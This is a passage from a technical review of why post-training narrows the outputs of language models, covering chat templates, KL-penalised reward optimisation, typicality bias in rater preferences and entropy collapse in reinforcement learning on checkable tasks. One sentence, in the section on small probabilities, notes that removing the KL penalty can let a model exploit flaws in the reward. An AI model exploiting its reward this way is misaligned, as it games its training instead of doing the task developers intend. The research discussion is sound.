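| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different shares in their text, including 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics. Their 38% for MBPP is probably the share that came from removed errors, since their distances imply that 62% of the loss remains.

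On most of these tests, post-training both removed mistakes and made the correct answers more alike. The HumanEval figure is the least trustworthy. With sixteen attempts at each problem, the base model solved only 14% of the problems even once, so its average for correct answers covers at most 23 problems, while the Instruct model's covers nearly all 164. MBPP is a useful check because working programs became more alike in structure there too, with the average distance between their syntax trees falling from 0.93 to 0.69.

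Losing correct alternatives makes voting less useful. Users can improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, but only if the samples make different mistakes. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both got about 49% right on one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting added 15 percentage points to its score, compared with 7 for Think.

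Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was meant to expose.

### Is the training data responsible?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the narrowing more to the training data than to the training method. In their account, two related teacher models write similar answers, and a model that imitates them learns that narrow range. Song's survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader point that this kind of training uses only the responses in its data, so the source of those responses limits what a model can learn from it.

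The Olmo 3 comparison cannot establish the cause, because nobody varied the number of teachers while keeping everything else fixed. The Think and Instruct data differ in the number of sources, but also in whether they include reasoning, function calls and multi-turn conversations. The two routes also start from different models. All 13 models are the same size, and the result may not hold at other sizes, since the order of the stages reversed between the two sizes of OLMo 2.

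The sampling settings are a smaller concern. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, which lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11%, far too little to account for a 62% loss. But they checked this only on the base model. Post-trained models might respond differently to temperature, and that could easily alter a difference of 4% or 5% between stages.

Experiments that deliberately vary the fine-tuning data provide better evidence. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on either diverse or similar worked solutions, then gave both groups the same reinforcement learning. After 75 steps, they sampled 32 responses to each of 3,822 checkable problems and measured how varied the correct ones were, using the proportion of two-word sequences that a pair of answers did not share. Correct answers were more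 varied after training on diverse solutions, so the effect of the data survived reinforcement learning. The score measures only wording, though, and two differently worded answers may follow the same reasoning.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) partly addresses that gap. In its experiments, the source and amount of fine-tuning data strongly affected how well models generalised, and the best results were associated with wider coverage of rare solution methods. Both studies make it likely that fine-tuning data influence variety, but neither tests whether using more teachers would have changed Olmo 3.

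### Chat templates

The format of the prompt can narrow answers even when the weights stay the same. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, giving each request both with the full template and as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the embedding distance between completions of a short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked 1,024 times for a random piece of news, a model produced almost only science stories with the template, but a mix of sport, health, politics and other topics without it.

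Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only slightly, and answers were less varied even with plain user and assistant labels than with the instruction alone. The template also lowered next-token entropy early in the answer, where Yang and colleagues found the largest gap between base and post-trained models.

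Some of the variety without a template probably comes from the model failing to do the task. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template. When they tested it without the template, its accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K and from 31% to 16% on IFEval. A reward model also scored the templated answers higher on a set of 805 general requests.

They also trained a copy without any template, which makes for a cleaner comparison because its prompts matched its training. On short stories, its embedding distance was 0.40, against 0.36 for the templated model and 0.47 for the templated model with a bare prompt. Most of the bare prompt's gain on stories therefore came from the mismatch between training and prompt. On factual questions, the copy without a template scored 0.72 against the templated model's 0.50. It was also slightly more accurate on both GSM8K and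 IFEval, so the template seems to have reduced variety there without any benefit.

Comparisons that give a template only to the post-trained model therefore probably overstate how much the change in weights alone narrows answers. West and Potts made this kind of comparison, as did Yang and colleagues. Karouzos and colleagues report no test without templates, so the size of the template's effect in Olmo 3 is unknown.

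## Why optimising for reward concentrates probability

A model can become repetitive during fine-tuning because it imitates repetitive examples. Reinforcement learning gives the model scores rather than examples, yet it can also concentrate the model's answers. One explanation is that the distribution of answers that scores best under the training objective is narrow. If so, a developer with perfect data and unlimited computing power would still get repetitive answers.

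### The best distribution under a KL penalty

For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to a whole answer $y$, $R(y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, from which training starts. The usual objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where a larger penalty strength $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Writing both terms as one sum gives

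$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to one. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The developer's choice of reward, reference model and penalty strength therefore determines the target distribution.

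GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the shape of this target by comparing two answers, which makes $Z$ cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, a small difference in reward can become an enormous difference in probability:

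| Penalty strength β | Probability ratio for a reward gap of 0.01 | For a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used strength for the KL penalty. At that strength, if a reward model scores two equally funny jokes at 0.80 and 0.81, the best policy almost never produces the one scored 0.80.

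When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the best policy keeps the reference model's preference between them. This is usual on checkable tasks, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 45% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. At a β of 0.1, the best policy uses algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10%, and almost never fails. The ratio of algebra to geometry is still 9 to 1, and lowering β further would not change it.

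GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Compared with the reference model, however, the best policy has lost only incorrect answers, and the effective number of correct methods is 1.4 for both.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer ends up more likely. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues compared an answer with a reward of 1 to one with a reward of 0.75 that was 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the preference will switch at a β of 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

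Developers sometimes add a bonus for entropy, with a weight $\eta$. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{R(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

If $\eta$ equals $\beta$, the 9 to 1 ratio becomes 3 to 1. But the bonus also halves the influence of the reward, so wrong answers become more likely.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences

Many researchers instead blame the loss of diversity on the direction of the KL divergence. The textbook illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\text{target})$, puts the curve over one peak, because it heavily penalises placing probability where the target has almost none. Minimising the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target}\|\pi)$, stretches the curve over both. The reverse divergence is therefore called "mode-seeking" and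 the forward "mass-covering". Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to mode-seeking, as does *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which proposes approximating the forward divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) presents the choice as an overlooked way to preserve diversity.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the illustration depends on a curve too simple to fit its target. A model that can set each answer's probability separately can match both peaks, making both divergences zero. Their simulations with such a distribution recovered both peaks whichever divergence they minimised. A large language model is much closer to this case than to a single bell curve, so the shape of the target matters more than the choice of divergence.

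Swapping the penalty for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ also doesn't turn training into forward-KL fitting. It changes the target to

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal rewards, 9 to 1 again stays 9 to 1.

When rewards are unequal, the type of penalty makes a large difference. Suppose two answers each have half the reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.05, the formula makes the better answer 4.2 times as likely as the weaker one, compared with 7.4 times under the usual penalty. At a β of 0.001, the ratio is 200, so a user would see the weaker answer about once in 200 samples, whereas under the usual penalty they would practically never see it.

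Mode-seeking may also explain the narrowing when training stops before the model reaches the target distribution. The model learns only from answers it samples, so once an answer is too rare to appear, the samples can't directly raise its probability again.

### Changing the reward

If the target is too narrow, a developer can choose another. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. It uses a quality threshold $\tau$ and an anchor $z$, the good answer in the batch that is most probable under the reference model:

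$$\bar R(y)=\begin{cases}R(y) & \text{if } R(y)<\tau\\[2pt] R(z)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] & \text{if } R(y)\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

In the example with a β of 0.1, the geometry solution gets an extra reward of 0.22. The target multiplies the solution's probability by $e^{2.2}$, or about 9, which cancels the reference model's bias towards algebra.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarding both answers equally. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format.

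They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, with rewards from a reward model. For comparison they used GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt:

| Training | Quality score from a separate reward model | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
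| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

This is weaker evidence. MARA improved quality and the range of wording, but it did not raise embedding distance above the level of ordinary training. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance. One likely reason embedding distance did not rise is that MARA equalises the probabilities of strings, not ideas. An idea that the model can word in a thousand ways would get a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one wording.

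In a drug-design task, MARA found 4% more unique high-reward molecules than the standard method, but it did not clearly increase the variety of their structures.

### Why a small probability is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them. They argue that a KL penalty protects both models from mode collapse because it leaves every possible output with some probability. The premise is correct, since the formula for $\pi^*$ never gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model can produce.

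A policy can give every answer some probability, which is called full support, and still put almost all of its probability on one answer. Suppose a reference model spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers, one of which earns 0.1 more reward than the rest. At a β of 0.01, the best policy gives that answer 99.6% and each of the others about 0.0045%. All 100 answers remain possible, but the effective number of answers is 1.05, and sixteen samples would all be identical 93% of the time.

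*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves the general point for the KL penalty and a symmetrical relative of it. For any fixed penalty strength, a large enough reward gap pushes the best strategy's share as close to 100% as one likes. With the usual KL penalty, the required gap is easy to calculate. If the best strategy has a share $p$ under the reference model and leads every other by at least $\Delta$, the others together keep no more than $\epsilon$ once

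$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\ge\ln\frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon}$$

A strategy that starts at 1% takes at least 99% when the gap is 9.2 times β.

A strong enough penalty for diverging from the reference model preserves that model's variety, but the trained model then learns less from the reward. *SAGE* warns that removing the penalty can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, and proposes reshaping the reference distribution instead.

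### When raters prefer familiar text

The reward itself may favour answers that are already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which also proposes a prompting remedy, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Their model of the reward is

$$R(y)=R_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

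where $R_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}\,e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the bias therefore sharpens the distribution much as a lower temperature would. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. Three equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the effective number of jokes falls from 2.5 to 1.8. Unlike the narrowing in the 9 to 1 example, this removes good alternatives. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more faithfully. More preference data would not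 remove the bias either.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed the average log-probability per token of each response under a large base model. They then fitted

$$\log\frac{P(\text{response 1 more helpful})}{P(\text{response 2 more helpful})}=\alpha\,(\bar\ell_1-\bar\ell_2)$$

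where $\bar\ell$ is that average. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave slightly lower values of $\alpha$, 0.46 and 0.49.

The evidence for a preference is strong, but its cause is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer response may also be more probable under a base model, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect real quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was more probable in 52% to 62% of pairs, but these tests did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset.

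The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula for the best policy uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of $N$ tokens, a bias on the average gives an exponent of only $1+\alpha/(\beta N)$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 200 tokens, the exponent is 1.03, not 6.7. The bias can still matter over a whole answer. If one answer's average log-probability is 0.25 per token higher than another's, the bias raises its probability relative to the other's about fourfold. The HelpSteer estimate is therefore better evidence for a moderate push towards familiar answers than for near-total collapse.

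### Explanations based on the path of learning

The Qwen model must have settled on a single number because of how training moved the probabilities. Typicality bias cannot explain it, since no raters were involved, and neither can unequal rewards, since both numbers earned the same reward. The best policy would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that chooses among a few outcomes. Each has a score $z_i$ and a softmax probability $p_i$. There is no KL penalty, and training raises the average reward $\bar R$ by following its gradient. Each score then changes at the rate $p_i(R_i-\bar R)$, so for any two outcomes

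$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(R_i-\bar R)-p_j(R_j-\bar R)$$

Each bracket is multiplied by the answer's probability, so a common answer gains more than a rare one with the same reward. At the start of the algebra example, the average reward is 0.5. Algebra's score rises at a rate of 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and geometry's at 0.025, so the gap between them widens.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same equation and shows that $e^{-z_i}$ changes at a rate that does not depend on $z_i$ separately. The difference between these quantities for two equally rewarded answers therefore stays constant, which makes the example easy to solve. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, the ratio changes as follows:

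| Accuracy | Algebra to geometry |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 25 to 1 |
| 99% | 80 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 250 to 1 |

The model loses a correct method while it learns to avoid errors, even though the reward never favours one correct method over the other. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, without a penalty, the training process alone determines how the model divides its probability among correct answers, so nothing restores the lost method.

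Sinha and colleagues go further, claiming that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimiser or regularisation. Their equation doesn't support that when rewards are equal. With natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of an update by how much the distribution changes, the right-hand side becomes $R_i-R_j$. This is zero when rewards are equal, so if one answer is nine times as likely as another, it stays that way. A KL penalty also changes the equation, and makes $\pi^*$ the point where the updates stop. The claim is stronger for unequal rewards without a penalty, where maximising the average reward means giving all the probability to the best answer.

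Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. This cancels the advantage of being common, and training settles at

$$p_i=\frac{R_i}{\sum_k R_k}$$

If a model is trained to give answers probability in proportion to their reward, two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would get 53% and 47%. This method suits tasks where wrong answers earn nothing, because small rewards can add up. A hundred mediocre answers with rewards of 0.1 each would together get ten times the probability of one excellent answer with a reward of 1.

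In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate each probability from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on block structures and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. Other group sizes and settings gave 18% to 44% on causal graphs, compared with GRPO's 16%.

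The method depends on recognising when two answers are the same. If every essay in a group of 16 is a different string, each has a frequency of 1/16, and the scaling multiplies all their rewards by the same factor. Variety can also disappear at a finer level. In a grid task with two equally rewarded destinations, a model trained with the method kept going to both, but used only a few of the routes to each.

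The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes this concentration to the estimate of the usual reward, against which training compares each new reward. In its example, a model continues "We had a" with either "wedding", which gets a reward of 1, or "party", which gets 0.5. Training resets the estimate to the latest reward after each sample. After each "party" the estimate is 0.5, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds it and training makes "wedding" more likely again. After four samples, the probability of "wedding" has risen from 50% to 88%, and it continues towards 100%.

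The post proposes a separate estimate for each continuation. Once these estimates are accurate, the updates stop, and each continuation's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. "Wedding" then gets about 62%. The resulting policy is also the best one under a strong KL penalty, with a β of 1.

Commenters replied that the estimate jumps because of the learning rate in the example, and that this does not cause mode collapse in general. Sinha and colleagues' equation supports them, because it uses the exact average reward and the probability of "wedding" still approaches 100%. The experimental evidence for the fix is also weak. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tiny transformer trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, learned the best strategy. The modified version kept mixing its moves, but its results varied between trials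 and may have been drifting towards random play. The post's main author later thought RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models, but still defended the theoretical analysis.

Chance can also eliminate an answer when training uses small groups of samples. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which one of two equally fit variants can disappear from a population by luck. The random fluctuations shrink roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the group size.

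### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results for two equally good answers with a 9 to 1 ratio in the reference model:

| Explanation | Predicted ratio after training | Change that should alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the best policy | Stays at 9 to 1 | A different reward, such as MARA's |
| Typicality bias | Rises to 81 to 1 if α = β | Removing the preference for familiar text from the reward |
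| Probability-weighted updates | Rises, and more so if the model has many errors to unlearn | Natural gradient ascent or inverse probability scaling |
| Sampling noise | Varies between runs, and the rarer answer sometimes wins | Larger groups of samples |

Another test is to start training from a model that gives two answers in a ratio of 1 to 9, while keeping a reference model that gives them in a ratio of 9 to 1. If training reaches the best policy, the ratio becomes 9 to 1. If the path training takes matters more, the answer that was more common at the start should dominate.

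In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, most ordinary runs settled on the number that the base model preferred. Probability-weighted updates would have this effect, but sampling noise would also favour the more common answer. Repeating the runs with larger groups would help separate the two explanations, because larger groups should reduce only the noise.

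## Entropy loss in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

When developers train a model on problems that a program can check, its token entropy usually drops within a few hundred steps, often to nearly zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and many blame it for the plateau that such training tends to reach. The probability-weighted updates described in the previous section explain part of the drop, but real training updates individual tokens, and some affect entropy far more than others.

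### The training loop

Most of the experiments use GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program gives each answer a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

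A common token appears in many answers, both correct and wrong, so training raises and lowers its probability many times. These changes would roughly cancel if a token's probability were unrelated to success. But a pretrained model's likelier choices tend to be better, so common tokens become more probable overall. The distribution sharpens, and the answers in the next group are more alike.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed this process in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, training them on mathematics and code without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the loss in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

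Low entropy can also slow learning. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, cite a more general limit on the gradient of the average reward $V$, which determines the size of the updates:

$$\lVert\nabla V\rVert\le 2H$$

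As the entropy $H$ approaches zero, so does the largest possible gradient.

A collapsed model can still word its answers in many ways. At an average entropy of 0.018 nats per token, which is typical after collapse, a 1,000-token answer has a total entropy of 18 nats. A uniform choice among about 66 million texts has the same entropy, though many of the model's answers may differ only in trivial wording.

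### The entropy-performance law

Cui and colleagues found that one curve links a model's accuracy $R$ on test problems to its average token entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Since $e^H$ is an effective number of next tokens, the law means that accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls towards one. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$, it gives:

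| Entropy | Effective number of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

Entropy cannot go below zero, so this model can never pass 0.6, however long it trains.

The fit is close. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. The coefficients were the same for three training algorithms. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a law of the same form, but the derivation assumes that the fully trained model earns the maximum reward and that the learning rate shrinks exponentially.

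A close fit between accuracy and entropy does not prove that entropy must fall for accuracy to rise. In an ordinary run, accuracy rises, entropy falls, and both level off, so some smooth curve will connect them whatever the cause. The better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran that test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, and the final entropy was 0.31. An ordinary run reached 45.0% with a final entropy of 0.018. With the bonus, the model therefore gained as much accuracy while keeping most of its entropy. The law may still describe runs without entropy control, the only kind Cui and colleagues fitted it to, but the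 ceiling it predicts is not a limit of the model itself.

Jin and colleagues also measured rank correlations between entropy and single-attempt accuracy, which the law predicts should be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.89 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, but 0.42 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 0.63 on the instruction-following test IFEval. The other four correlations were within 0.15 of zero.

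### Which tokens lower the entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall through covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $\eta$ is the size of the update, natural gradient ascent changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

Suppose a model continues a solution with "so" 80% of the time and "but" 20% of the time. If "so" leads to success more often, its advantage might be 0.1 and that of "but" −0.4. The covariance between $\log \pi(a)$ and $A(a)$ is then 0.11, and an update with an $\eta$ of 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.489. If the advantages had the opposite signs, the entropy would rise to 0.511. For the ordinary policy gradient, $\pi(a)A(a)$ replaces $A(a)$ in the covariance.

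In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance followed the rate at which entropy fell and stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easier problems, where the model's confidence better predicted success. It was also concentrated in a few tokens. At the first step, the top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, argue that this formula predicts entropy changes poorly. In three Qwen models, its estimates had rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 with the measured changes. They attribute this to its assumption that entropy is the same across the problems in a batch. Their own formula, which also accounts for the entropy at each position, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

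In their formula, the direction of the change depends on whether a token's probability is above or below $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of tokens at that position:

| | Token above the threshold | Token below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In the example the threshold is 0.61. Rewarding "so" therefore lowers the entropy and rewarding "but" raises it, as both accounts predict. A quantity can follow the overall trend of a run and still predict individual changes poorly, so the criticism counts more against the covariance formula as an estimator than against the underlying idea.

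Jin and colleagues attribute most of the entropy loss to tokens with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own runs. This happens because a model samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding successful answers mainly makes those tokens even more likely, while punishing failed answers mainly makes them less likely.

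Clipping, a safety feature of GRPO, adds to the entropy loss. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops it from raising a token's probability once that probability is more than 20% higher than when the model wrote the batch. A token that started at 1% stops at about 1.2%. A token that started at 90% can never reach the limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore mostly blocks gains by rare tokens, which would raise entropy. A popular remedy called Clip-Higher raises the limit to 28%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training with Clip-Higher ended with an entropy of 0.54.

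A model's confidence also becomes less informative as its entropy collapses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens of correct answers than to those of wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap. Jin and colleagues found that this miscalibration was worse when they penalised entropy and milder when they rewarded it. The same run conditions changed both entropy and calibration, so the experiment does not establish that one causes the other.

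### Tests of entropy control

It is hard to choose a fixed weight for an entropy bonus in the reward, the obvious remedy for entropy loss. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried five weights on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long reasoning. Entropy still fell towards zero with a weight of 0.0001, but at 0.0005 or more it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. In another pair of runs, the same weight of 0.001 made entropy fall steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rise steadily on another.

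They therefore let the weight change during training. It rises by 0.005 after each step in which entropy is below a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.005 when entropy is above it. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target. In a run that made four updates per batch, this prevented collapse and improved test scores, although entropy remained unstable.

Making only one update per batch also worked. With two or four updates, the later ones use answers that an earlier version of the model wrote. In those runs, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps and test scores no longer improved consistently. With one update, scores rose more slowly at first but ended higher. After 2,700 steps, the model averaged 69.2% on the 2024 AIME and 53.3% on the 2025 AIME.

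Changing the group size from 4 to 8 to 16 made no significant difference to entropy in these single-update runs. If sampling noise were a major cause of the decline, larger groups should have slowed it. The temperature used to generate the training answers had a larger effect. At 0.6, entropy was either very low from the start or fell close to zero within about 100 steps, while a temperature of 1 left more room for learning. *STARE* (2026) notes that a higher temperature only delays collapse.

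A KL penalty towards the reference model also keeps entropy stable, but it can hold back learning. Cui and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy, and He and colleagues found that a penalty strength of 0.001 pulled the model back to its starting point in a later stage of training.

Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random 0.02% of tokens, chosen from those with high covariance, out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Other researchers have since tested both methods, with weaker results. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics tests, in per cent. The tests and training settings differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

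| Tested by | Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | 41.2 | – |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |

Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, gives less weight to every token for which their formula predicts a large rise or fall in entropy. It had the highest score on both of their models, at 48.6% and 45.2%. As with Clip-Cov, the strongest results come from the method's inventors, and these comparisons include no independent test of STEER.

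The level of entropy seems to matter little for single-attempt accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained 19 versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B whose final entropies differed by a factor of 60, yet their average accuracies on mathematics were all between 42.2% and 45.7%. Cui and colleagues also saw no relationship between performance and the entropy level their methods set.

Entropy has a clearer link with pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. The four versions that ended with an entropy below 0.02 scored 67.7% to 71.3% on the mathematics tests, while the ten that ended above 0.1 scored 72.0% to 75.8%. Each version was trained only once, but the two groups' scores do not overlap. Collapse in these experiments reduced the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts, while its typical answer was about as good.

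### New solutions or sharper old ones

Pass@k is also at the centre of a dispute over whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of success in $k$ independent attempts is

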